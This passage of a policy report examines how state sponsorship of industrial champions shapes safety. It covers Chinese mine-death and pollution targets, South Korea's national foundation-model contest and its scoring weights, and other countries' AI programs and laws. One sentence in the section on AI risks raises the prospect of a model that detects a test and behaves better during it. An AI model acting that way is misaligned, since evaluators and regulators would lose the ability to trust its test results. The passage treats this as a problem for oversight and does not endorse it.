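Fisman and Wang (2015) studied companies instead of places. Their data cover listed companies in construction, chemicals, mining and metals between 2008 and 2013, with 1,475 company-years and 1,332 deaths. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been at least a deputy mayor in its home city, or had held an equally senior post in provincial or central government.

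Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned, but such differences explain only part of the gap. Among companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period, the death rate was more than twice as high when they had a connected executive as when they did not.

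The most likely reason is that inspectors left connected companies alone. Among companies whose status changed, none of those with a connected executive had a publicly reported major safety violation in years without a death, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. In years with a death, both groups had a rate of about 16%, so connections seem to have protected companies only until somebody died. Investors seemed to know this, since connected companies' shares fell about 8% more than other companies' over the 30 trading days after a fatal accident.

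The "no safety, no promotion" rules had their largest effect on connected companies. In provinces that adopted a rule during the period, death rates fell by 86% at these companies and by 30% at the others. Deaths were falling nationwide anyway, so the difference between the two groups is better evidence than either figure alone. The difference remained when Fisman and Wang compared companies within the same province and year. However, provinces that relied more on coal were more likely to have a rule, so adoption was not random.

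The improvement in safety may have come with weaker enforcement of environmental rules. Connected companies were about as likely as others to be fined for pollution before their province had a rule, but about 15 percentage points less likely afterward. Fisman and Wang suggest that these companies began using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead of safety rules, much as the multitask model predicts when a sponsor rewards only one kind of care. This result is weaker than the one for deaths because it loses statistical significance when they compare each company only with itself.

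A national AI champion has close ties to the state almost by definition, so the finding on connected companies is relevant. But the study measures connections by executives' careers, and the results don't change when Fisman and Wang adjust for state ownership. The risk they identify is that inspectors defer to powerful people, and a government can reduce that deference without giving up its stake in the firm.

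### Targets for pollution

In late 2005 the central government made cuts in sulfur dioxide emissions the main criterion for judging city leaders. In *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, Chen, Li and Lu (2018) used a difference-in-differences comparison and found that the new system reduced both emissions and economic growth. The loss of growth suggests that the effort was at least partly real, because an official who only falsified the emissions figures would not have needed to give up growth.

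*Environmental target and government performance in China* (2023) also finds that mandatory targets reduced the two pollutants they covered. Cities given a special environmental designation under a separate policy cut only air pollution.

Other studies are more optimistic about growth. *Target-setting, political incentives, and the tricky trade-off* compares cities' growth targets with fine-particle pollution from 2001 to 2010. It concludes that growth and clean air tend to stop conflicting once environmental results count in officials' evaluations. The economists Xu and Nakajima find that coal mine regulation was associated with better regional economic performance between 1995 and 2009. These studies examine different harms, and a rule that closes wasteful small mines may well cost less than one that restricts power stations. A government that wants AI developers to catch up quickly would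 be safer planning around Chen and colleagues' result, which suggests that adding a serious safety target may slow progress.

### What changed when outsiders did the measuring

Local governments used to report their own air quality, even though the central government judged them by the results. China then installed automatic monitors, beginning in 2014 according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the day of the switch. Reported levels of PM10, small particles that people can inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

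The 35% jump in reported pollution on the day automated monitoring began measures the earlier underreporting, because the air cannot have become that much dirtier in a day. If the true level did not change, the old figures had been about 26% below it. The working version of the paper finds that poorer and more polluted cities had underreported the most. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, which suggests that false figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

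A mayor has more reason to hide deaths when the mayor's own staff count them. Suppose a city may have no more than 100 accidental deaths a year, and its mayor will lose a promotion worth 20 points if the city misses that target. The mayor loses 1 point in growth for each death prevented. For each death hidden, the mayor loses 0.25 points if the mayor's own staff keep the count, but 2 points if an outside agency does, because the agency will probably find out. The mayor chooses the option that loses the fewest points overall.

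| Deaths if the mayor does nothing | Mayor's staff count | Outside agency counts |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Does nothing: 95 die, 95 reported | Does nothing: 95 die, 95 reported |
| 112 | Hides 12 for 3 points: 112 die, 100 reported | Prevents 12 for 12 points: 100 die, 100 reported |
| 125 | Hides 25 for 6.25 points: 125 die, 100 reported | Gives up the promotion: 125 die, 125 reported |

The outside agency saves lives only in the middle row. In the top row the mayor has already met the target, and in the bottom row the mayor would lose 25 points by preventing deaths, more than the promotion is worth. An independent count therefore works best with a target that is demanding but within reach. In the middle row, reported deaths would rise from 100 to 112 when the agency first arrived, before the mayor had time to prevent any. A government that mistook this rise for a decline in safety might punish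 the city when its figures had only become more accurate.

### How much of the improvement was real

Officially reported coal mine deaths fell from about 7,000 in 2002 to just under 2,000 in 2011, while output more than doubled. For false reporting to explain the whole fall, officials would have had to hide more than 5,000 deaths in 2011 alone. They certainly hid some, and Fisman and Wang cite a mine owner in Hebei who almost managed to conceal an accident that killed 35 miners in 2008. But it is hard to believe that officials hid thousands of deaths every year from families, journalists and a central inspectorate.

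Most of the improvement was therefore probably real, but the death ceilings were not its only cause. Deaths began to fall steadily in 2003, a year before the ceilings, when the central government was strengthening the inspectorate. The government also closed many small, dangerous mines, and China was becoming richer. The bunching of reports just below the ceiling is compatible with a real overall decline, but it shows that the figures are least reliable where an official's career depends on them most.

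### How far AI risks resemble deaths and pollution

Coal mine deaths were well suited to a target because they were frequent, hard to dispute and easy to assign to a place. In a province with hundreds of deaths a year, officials could tell within a year or two whether safety was improving. Some AI harms are similar. An outside tester can measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions, and can do so repeatedly, as with air quality monitoring.

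Disasters are too rare for penalties to give officials much reason to prevent them. If a national champion's models have a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, an official who serves for five years has a 90% chance of leaving office without one. Careful work that halved the risk would raise that chance only to 95%. China had a similar problem with mine safety. The governor of Shanxi lost his post after a mining disaster killed 277 people in 2008, but punishing him did not end such accidents. The blogger jamieclaw (2026), in *China's coal mine dead*, counted at least 82 deaths in a mine explosion in the same province in May 2026.

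A government that wants to prevent rare disasters has to reward something it can observe earlier, such as test results, working safeguards or reports of near misses. Near misses are a risky measure if developers report their own. In 2008, China tightened its rules on disclosing workplace deaths, and the share of listed companies reporting at least one death in the industries Fisman and Wang studied rose eightfold in a year, although their workplaces had not become eight times as dangerous. An AI developer that monitors its systems closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a ministry that ranks developers by reported incidents would punish the more careful one.

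Independent testing would help, but AI is harder to test than air quality. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into automatic air monitors to lower the readings, and a court later jailed them. An AI model that detects a test and behaves better during it may leave no physical evidence like the gauze.

China's central government also had good reason to want accurate information about mine safety and air quality, because it was monitoring local officials and could blame them for failures. A national AI ministry is usually less detached, because it shares the blame if its own champion fails a test.

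## South Korea's contest to choose national AI models

South Korea's science ministry ranks AI developers much as China's provinces ranked their mayors. It scores a small group of developers about every six months and stops supporting whichever scores lowest. It has published detailed scores, so outsiders can estimate how much safety counted in the ranking.

### From fifteen applicants to three teams

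The ministry launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The ministry wanted models that South Korean organizations could train, change and run without relying on a foreign laboratory. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

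Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five. LG AI Research and SK Telecom belong to two of the largest chaebol. Naver Cloud is part of the country's main search company, NC AI comes from a games company, and Upstage is a startup.

Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe the first round of support. The government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and divided them among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, most of which all the teams shared, and gave each team about $2 million more to buy its own. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan, Wang and Patel put the project's whole budget at around $350 million, which is tiny by the standards of the American laboratories.

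The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained, and to give the eliminated teams' resources to those still competing. It also revises its goals every six months, an approach it calls a "moving target", and agrees on each round's criteria with the teams. Six months is a short time for safety work, since a developer that spent two months testing a finished model for dangerous abilities would use up a third of the round.

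In the first evaluation, in January 2026, the ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert review and 25 for user ratings. LG led with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry eliminated NC AI for its low score. Naver Cloud had enough points to advance, but the ministry disqualified it because its model failed an originality test. The ministry had planned to eliminate only one team, so it had a place to fill. Naver declined to compete for that place, and the ministry gave it to Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people.

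The four teams published their new models in July, and on 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. Nine days later it released the full scores, because Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. Kim Hyun-ah (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, lists them:

| Category | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
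| International capability index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| National benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Users: heads of AI startups | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Users: general public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70.6** | **69.9** | **69.0** | **65.8** |

The capability index comes from Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm. The National Information Society Agency, a government body, runs the national benchmark. Ten outside experts judged each team's technology, plans and likely benefit to the country. The users were 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public.

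Motif won the capability index by ten points but came last with the experts and both groups of users. The company complained that the users knew whose model they were rating and might have favored well-known companies. Kan and colleagues found Motif's last place "baffling", since it had trained what they considered the best open model outside China. Others in the industry worried about teams tuning their models to the tests. Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reports for the news site iNews24 that an American data company had offered to help the contestants raise particular benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorization, though it sees only a model's answers and not the data it was trained on.

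Motif filed an objection but did not get its place back. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are in the third round, each with about 1,000 chips for six months. A ministry official valued that support at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team in a briefing that Ahn Se-jun (2026) transcribed. The ministry expects to name the two finalists in February 2027.

### How much safety counted

The capability index combines nine tests of skills such as coding, scientific reasoning and office work, which Seo Hyo-bin (2026) lists in a report on the index results. One test accounts for made-up answers, but none measures whether a model will help with an attack or behave dangerously. The experts had no separate category for safety either. Users could penalize an unsafe model, but each member of the public gave only one overall rating. Lee Na-yeon (2026), of ZDNet Korea, quotes a panelist who got a model to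 swear by asking it to help create a character, and who wanted stricter filters.

Safety had its own points only in the 15-point national benchmark. Seo Hyo-bin's (2026) account of the ministry's August breakdown lists seven areas, including safety, while Kim Hyun-ah lists eight, with "safety" and "social safety" as separate areas. Neither gives the weights, so safety's share of the 15 points is unclear. The eight areas cannot have been weighted equally, because Upstage received fewer points than SK Telecom (13.3 against 13.4) despite a higher raw total (732.4 against 728.7). SK Telecom did well in knowledge and Korean, so those areas may have counted for more.

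Equal weighting is therefore only a working assumption. If each area is also marked out of 100, it gives these values:

| | Seven areas, one for safety | Eight areas, two for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Contest points available for safety | 2.1 | 3.75 |
| Value of ten more points in every safety area | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Value of ten more points on the capability index | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, the last team to survive. Ten more points on the capability index would have closed 78% of that gap, compared with 7% (on the seven-area count) or 12% (on the eight-area count) for ten more points on safety. The teams also had little room to improve on safety, because their raw totals average about 90 points per area.

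Different weights would change these figures, but probably not the conclusion. If safety had made up half of the national benchmark, ten more points on safety would have added 0.75 points, still less than a third of what ten more points on the index would have added. The published totals support the same conclusion without any assumption about weights. The entire national benchmark separated the best team from the worst by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.1 on the index and 5.0 among users. Without the national benchmark, all four teams would have finished in the same order.

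In the multitask model described earlier, safety effort falls if the added reward for safety is less than g times the added reward for capability, where g is how much the two tasks compete for resources. The August rules added 0.25 contest points for each index point but only 0.02 to 0.04 for each safety point, so they would have drawn effort away from safety if g was above about 0.09 on the seven-area count, or 0.15 on the eight-area count. These thresholds are low, but the calculation assumes that an index point and a safety point take equal effort to earn.

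The pressure could be greater in February, when one of the three remaining teams will be eliminated. In August, third-placed LG was 0.9 points behind Upstage. It could have closed that gap with 3.6 more points on the index, or with 24 more points in each of two safety areas. The ministry is still discussing the third-round criteria with the teams, so the relative weight of the index and safety may change.

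All of this concerns incentives, and the published results don't show that any team cut its safety work to win. A developer may still test its models carefully because its customers or staff insist on it.

### A minimum standard for originality

The ministry's project notice defined an independent model as one that a South Korean team had designed and trained itself, instead of adapting a foreign one. Teams could use open-source designs, but they had to reset the weights and train the model from scratch. Naver Cloud had used ready-made components from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. According to Kan and colleagues, the government did not make clear that the rule covered such components until after the teams had submitted their models.

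Naver's benchmark results could not make up for this failure, just as a South Korean exporter in the 1960s could not make up for a missing inspection certificate by selling more. The rule was partly a security measure. Digital Today (2026) reports that the ministry wanted models that the country could run and improve in any situation, without foreign interference or leaks of state secrets. This protects the state from foreign suppliers but does not address harm that the models themselves could do to the public.

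The contest appears to have had no minimum standard for safety. The ministry's August breakdown included a minimum standard only for originality, and press accounts of the January round do not mention one for safety. If the full rules contain one, no team is known to have failed it. If the scoring areas were weighted equally, SK Telecom could have scored zero in both safety areas in August and still beaten Motif, because it would have lost at most 3.75 points of its 4.8-point lead.

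The ministry adjusted the rules when it thought they neglected something. After January, it responded to calls for closer checks on originality and usefulness by raising the points for wider use and benefits from 10 to 15. That five-point increase was larger than safety's entire share in August, which was 2.1 or 3.75 points depending on how it is counted. Safety probably gained a little too. The national benchmark was worth 10 points in January and apparently covered five areas, so safety would have had 2 points if the areas were weighted equally.

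Critics of the contest have mostly asked for other changes. The experts in Seo Hyo-bin's (2026) survey of proposals for the third round wanted more varied benchmarks, clearer measures of usability, and help for the eliminated teams.

### What the AI Safety Institute can do

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 and has carried out safety tests for the contest. It has also assessed AI systems for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they went into use. The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, told Kim Dong-won (2026) of ZDNet Korea that the institute provides evidence but does not license or stop releases. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its dangerous functions.

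The institute also has no assured access to models before release. The director said that companies do not let the institute in just because it wants to test something, and that it needs to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. The contest is a partial exception, since a team that wants the ministry's chips has to submit its model for evaluation. This is a benefit of the program, because the institute might otherwise have had no way to test some of these models until anyone could download them.

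The benefit depends on testing the models before they are published. The four teams published theirs in July, and the ministry's second evaluation began in early August. Unless the institute had tested the models before July, a bad result could have lowered a team's score but would have come too late to stop the release. Kan and colleagues report that the contest requires teams to publish all the technical components of their models, so this problem will recur unless testing comes first.

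Another weakness is the institute's lack of independence from the science ministry, which runs the contest. The institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded body under that ministry. Japan's nuclear safety agency had a similar position inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Nobody has shown that South Korea's science ministry influenced the institute's results.

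The institute's resources may also limit what it can find. The director said testers must now watch AI agents carry out long tasks in a simulated environment, which takes more computing power than checking answers to fixed questions. He has asked the government for an isolated facility where companies can test models without endangering other systems. He also wants private firms to take on specialized tests, and foreign governments to recognize South Korean results so that companies do not have to repeat the tests.

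In its AI action plan of February 2026, the government also told the science ministry to set up continuous security checks of independent AI models by the end of the year. The instruction does not make developers' chips or funding depend on the results.

### The 4.7 trillion won frontier program

By the autumn of 2026 the ministry doubted that its contest could produce a leading model. Minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said in August that the evaluation method might no longer suit a field that changes every three to six months. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials acknowledged how much rapid advances, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had changed the competition since they set the 95% target.

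The ministry has responded with a separate program worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), due to start in March 2027. The ministry plans to spend about 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data. The new program will invest in return for shares and require private investors to add funds, whereas the contest provides grants of chips and data. The program will cost about 39 times as much as the chips for all three teams in the current round of the contest.

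Parliament passed the budget on 2 December 2026. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports that it provides 9.4 trillion won for the ministry's AI work, about 85% more than in 2026. Kim gives the share for a top-level model as 4.6 trillion won, probably because the planned amounts for chips and data add up to 4.65 trillion and officials rounded them differently. According to Lee Na-yeon (2026), the ministry had said it would invite applications in December, once the budget passed, and choose where to invest around February.

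Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. In an October question-and-answer session reported by Ahn Se-jun (2026), he said the program could aim to come close to China's best models, including its open ones. He also said that companies and experts agreed the country would have to concentrate its resources to keep up. The contest will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries.

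Under the race models described earlier, concentrating resources could improve safety at home, because one well-funded developer has fewer domestic rivals. But the new program aims for a South Korean model capable enough that it might put pressure on foreign competitors, which the contest's models mostly do not. Such a model would also have more potential for harm. The effect on safety therefore depends heavily on the conditions attached to the funding.

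Those conditions were still unclear in mid-October, when Yoo Seon-hui (2026) complained in a Newsway column that the ministry had not explained how it would select companies. In their published answers about the program, the officials discussed the size of the investment, the rights of smaller firms and the possible role of the contest's finalists. They did not mention a safety requirement, though the ministry could still add one to the terms of investment.

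### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies whether or not a developer receives state support. Most of its duties concern the labeling of AI-generated material and "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring, but Article 32 requires developers of the most capable systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science minister.

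These duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the implementing decree adds conditions about how advanced and how risky a system is. The contest's models probably fall below the compute threshold. Motif had 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a realistic rate for training, together they would have completed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, a quarter of the threshold. At the same rate, the roughly 1,000 chips that each team now receives would reach about a sixth of it in six months. LG or SK Telecom could use more compute by adding their own chips.

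At that rate, the frontier program's 10,000 chips would pass the threshold in under four months, and Vera Rubin chips are faster than B200s. The act's safety duties are therefore likely to matter far more for the new program than they have for the contest.

Penalties are light even above the threshold. The act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The science ministry can order a developer to stop or correct a violation, and a developer that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $22,000. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. That period will end no earlier than January 2027, just before the ministry picks its two finalists. Losing 1,000 chips for six months would cost a team more than a thousand times the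 maximum fine, so the ministry has much more leverage as a sponsor than as a regulator.

### What resembles the 1970s

The contest shares several features with the system that built South Korea's heavy industry. The state chooses a few firms and gives them a scarce resource on good terms, in this case chips rather than credit. Officials set targets in discussions with the firms, then withdraw support from those that do worst. The ministry has also carried out its threats, removing Naver, one of the country's best-known technology companies, when it could have relaxed the originality rule.

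The frontier program follows the heavy industry drive more closely. The planners of 1973 preferred a few large producers, and the ministry now wants to concentrate its money instead of dividing it among contestants. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment. One lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, put the total at 16 trillion won including private money and asked whether the government would press companies to contribute. According to Seo Hyo-bin's (2026) report on the parliamentary audit, Bae answered that the ministry had first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists but decided on an open call to avoid favoritism.

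Bae also told parliament that failure of the frontier program could seriously affect the whole economy. A government that believes this will find it hard to withdraw its money, especially if it owns shares, just as Park Chung Hee's successors found it hard to stop funding the largest chaebol.

The biggest difference is the measure of success. An exporter succeeded when a foreign buyer paid for its goods, whereas an AI developer succeeds by scoring well on benchmarks and impressing ministry-chosen panels. No panelist had to buy the product. Some South Korean experts want public agencies to become the first customers for domestic AI, which suggests that developers have not yet faced the kind of market test that exporters did. However, the government can add safety to the scoring criteria whenever it chooses, which it could not do with an export order.

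The threat to withdraw support is also weaker than it was in the 1970s, when indebted firms could hardly do without their policy loans. Naver still had a large business of its own when it left the contest. Motif had raised only $17 million and may have to look abroad for money and chips, according to Kan and colleagues, but even it trained its model with about $15 million worth of computing. A safety condition would therefore most influence the startups in the contest and whichever company receives the 10,000 chips.

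South Korea is also now a democracy with a free press. Motif could challenge the ministry in public and obtain every team's scores, and lawmakers could question the minister about the frontier program. In the 1970s, the people harmed by the government's industrial drive had little chance to do either. Public scrutiny has so far focused on whether the contest was fair to the companies, and has not led the ministry to publish how much weight it gave to safety.

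## What other national AI programs reward and how their governments regulate

South Korea publishes its contestants' scores and drops the weakest developer on a schedule. None of the six programs in this table does both, and in most of them it is hard to tell what would lead the state to stop supporting a developer.

| Program | What the state provides | What it measures | What ends support | Is safety a condition of support? | Who regulates developers |
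|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion); local computing subsidies | Use of AI across the economy; independence from foreign chips | No published rule | No published condition, but the law requires tests before a public launch | The Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries |
| Japan | 387.3 billion yen (about $2.5 billion) for one main project; part of the computing costs of smaller ones | Benchmarks, research papers, private investment, use by Japanese firms | A failed review, at least once a year | Not in the published criteria | No AI regulator; ministries issue voluntary guidelines |
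| India | Chips below the market price; grants | Working models, especially for Indian languages | No announced rule | No announced pass mark | The electronics and IT ministry, mostly through voluntary guidelines |
| France, with the EU | State investment, public contracts, time on public supercomputers | No common score | Ordinary investment and purchasing decisions | No, but EU law sets duties | The European Commission's AI Office, for general-purpose models |
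| United Arab Emirates | State capital, energy, data centers, research institutes | Computing capacity, investment, foreign partnerships | The owners' decision | No published condition; US export licenses add security terms | No AI regulator |
| United States | Land, faster permits, tax relief, loans, export finance, some shareholdings | Speed of construction; foreign use of American technology | No scheduled review | No | Mainly states such as California |

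None of these governments has announced a safety target that developers must meet to keep their government funding or chips. China and the EU do impose safety duties, but through laws that apply to developers whether or not they receive state support.

### How closely each program follows the developmental-state model

Japan's program is the closest match. In June 2026 its industry ministry, METI, announced 387.3 billion yen in aid to help the country catch up with the United States and China in AI that controls robots, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. Noetra, a company that SoftBank and other firms founded, leads the project. It plans to open a computing center with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in June 2028, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*.

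Under its basic plan (2026), NEDO, the state agency that manages the money, will have outside experts review the models' performance every year to decide whether the project continues. METI's evaluation plan (2026) adds quarterly checks and ties each year's budget to reviews every six months. METI will also count conference papers (30 in the first year), private investment and users. It wants 80% of the state-supported firms that work on robots and similar machines to use the model by 2030, and Japanese firms to hold more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040.

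Of the targets in the six programs, Japan's 2040 market-share target is the closest to the export test that South Korean manufacturers faced, but the government can't use a 2040 result to decide whether to stop payments in 2027. Japan also has only one developer in its main program. South Korea's ministry could drop Naver and still have a contest, but METI could not drop Noetra without largely ending its project. The program's first goal is a model about as capable as the open ones that Japanese companies already use, so it puts little pressure on the leading laboratories for now.

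An older Japanese program, GENIAC, spreads smaller sums more widely. It pays half of a large company's computing costs and a fixed amount for small firms and startups, according to slides from AIST (2025), a state research institute. METI lists 16 projects in GENIAC's fourth round.

China's approach is looser. Its national AI fund started in early 2025 with money from a state semiconductor fund, and in 2026 it was reportedly close to investing in the developer DeepSeek. In The Wire China, law professor Angela Huyue Zhang calls the system "platform state capitalism", in which the state attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with each other and restricts their exit, much as a large online platform treats its sellers. Private companies also help select which developers get funding. Alibaba has reportedly invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, partly with credits for its own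 cloud services. No ministry is known to rank these developers and eliminate the lowest-ranked. They still compete hard with each other, and people around the world use DeepSeek's open models.

India directs chips to AI developers much as Park's government directed credit to firms. Sarvam AI, the first developer the IndiaAI Mission chose, was allotted 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months in 2025. Park's government could cut off credit to firms that missed export targets, but the mission has announced no rule for cutting off a developer whose model performs poorly. Amsden criticized industrial policy in much of the developing world for giving firms cheap loans without requiring them to perform, and her criticism may apply to India's program too.

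France acts mainly as Mistral's investor and customer. The state investment bank Bpifrance has invested in the company, and Mistral trained an early model partly on Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy. But private investors have invested far more, and in 2025 the Dutch equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder. Mistral could probably survive without the French state, which limits what the state can demand.

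In the United Arab Emirates, the people who would discipline the national champion also run it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both the AI company G42 and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. G42 has voluntarily published a safety framework. It has the most to lose from breaking the conditions set by the US government, which licenses its Nvidia chips and wants to keep them away from China. Those conditions protect the chips but don't cover what G42's models might do.

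The United States isn't catching up with anyone in AI models, so its policy there is by definition not that of a developmental state. The description fits better in chip manufacturing, where Intel has fallen behind Taiwan's TSMC. In *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Brian Chen describes how the Trump administration makes data centers cheaper and quicker to build, finances exports of American AI systems and buys shares in suppliers. Chen wants the government to use the same powers to help workers instead, so his judgments are political, but he cites the executive orders behind many of the policies he describes.

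Little of this support depends on performance. Exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the government an estimated $19 billion in 2025, more than twice the $8.9 billion it agreed to invest in Intel. Companies keep the exemption regardless of how well their models perform. Federal officials also have less financial leverage over the largest firms than an Asian ministry had over an indebted exporter. Five of these firms invested about $342 billion in 2025.

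### Japan's conditions on carbon

Japan already makes AI support depend on limiting one harm to outsiders, carbon dioxide emissions. NEDO's call for proposals (2026) admits only projects that will help cut these emissions in Japan. Companies with large emissions must also set a target for 2030, have a third party verify their figures, and publish their progress every year. A company that misses its target must buy carbon credits or explain the failure publicly.

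The selection criteria contain nothing similar for the dangers of the model itself. They cover goals, schedules, staff, plans for wider use, respect for intellectual property and protection against leaks of technology. A company can also earn extra points for a certified record on employing women. Applicants must identify the project's main risks, but the examples given are technical problems, data and computing resources. NEDO could still put safety terms in the project contract, and its plan to own the intellectual property in the main model gives it an unusual basis for doing so.

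METI's evaluation plan also sets a target of at least one model a year whose weights developers can use. According to NEDO's summary of the winning proposal, Noetra will start releasing weights within Japan before the project ends. Noetra therefore has a yearly target for releasing weights it may be unable to recall, and the published plans don't require a safety test before release.

The Japanese government pays for safety work, mostly through separate programs. A METI research plan from January 2026 describes reliable methods for testing the safety of AI in robotics and similar fields as a precondition for more public and private investment. METI has also run a prize for finding and reducing the risks of generative AI. The prize catalogue (2026) lists the top three awards as 70, 50 and 30 million yen, together about 0.04% of the sum for Noetra's project. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's model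 developer and a firm linked to the champion, began joint safety research with a state institute in February 2026 (NICT, 2026), although the selection criteria didn't require it.

Japan's AI Safety Institute could supply a test but cannot make one binding. It had about 30 staff in March 2026, compared with about 200 at its British counterpart, according to its *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Its free testing tool came with 258 questions for a model and a 92-item checklist for the people running it. The tool sets no pass mark because the institute believes the necessary level of safety varies too much between uses.

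Companies told the institute that this vagueness is a problem. Its task force report on the testing tool (2026) draws on the views of about a dozen firms, including SB Intuitions, Fujitsu and Microsoft. They don't know how much testing will satisfy customers or their own managers. They also find safety spending hard to justify, because when it works, nothing happens. While accidents remain rare, accepting some risk can look more sensible than paying for tests. These opinions don't measure actual spending, but they suggest that a firm may neglect safety even when no rival is close behind.

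Japan's light AI regulation predates METI's choice of Noetra in 2026, so it was not a favor to Noetra. The voluntary guidelines date from 2024, and the AI law, which has no penalties, dates from 2025. METI's general wish to promote AI may have influenced both the regulation and the choice of Noetra, since METI wrote the guidelines with the communications ministry and oversees the agency that houses the safety institute's office. Japan's nuclear regulator was also once part of METI.

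### Sponsors as rule-makers in Europe and India

The clearest case of a government defending its champion comes from the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act. That June, the European Parliament voted to add duties for foundation models, and by October negotiators were close to agreeing on stricter rules for the most powerful ones. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

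Mistral, then seven months old, campaigned for the same change. Its advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and owned shares in the company. While in office, he had supported a strong role for European AI, so his views may have been sincere, but few startups have such access to a government.

The three governments did not get what they asked for. Under the compromise of December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, with some exemptions for open models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold, counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of such models must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The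 law leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which looks like a concession to France and its allies, but the duties in the law itself are binding.

The division of powers in Europe probably helped defeat the self-regulation proposal. France could bargain in the Council, where national governments vote, but it could not rewrite the law alone. The AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, belongs to the European Commission. If the French economy ministry had both sponsored Mistral and written the rules alone, the proposal would have had a much better chance.

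It is harder to say how much of the pressure came from sponsorship. American companies also lobbied for lighter rules, and TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had done so. Mistral later signed the code of practice, including its safety chapter, while Meta refused. But in July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in major parts of the act.

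They got a shorter delay, and only for part of the act. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the first date back 16 months to December 2027 and the second back 12 months to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The French and German governments had called for a delay, but the Commission also pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were late.

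The postponement is weak evidence that Europe was protecting Mistral. It mostly helps firms that build or use AI for hiring, lending or medical devices, including American ones, whereas the duties that apply directly to Mistral's models had been in force since August 2025. It is better evidence that arguments about competitiveness can persuade lawmakers to delay a safety deadline even after a law has passed.

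In India, one ministry both promoted and regulated AI, and it reversed itself much faster. On 1 March 2024 the electronics and IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to the public. Startup founders and investors protested. On 7 March the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, which the same ministry runs, and on 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement. The original notice was vague and its legal basis was doubtful, so withdrawing it may have been sensible. But the ministry did not replace it with a clearer testing requirement, and its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary.

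### China's filing and testing duties

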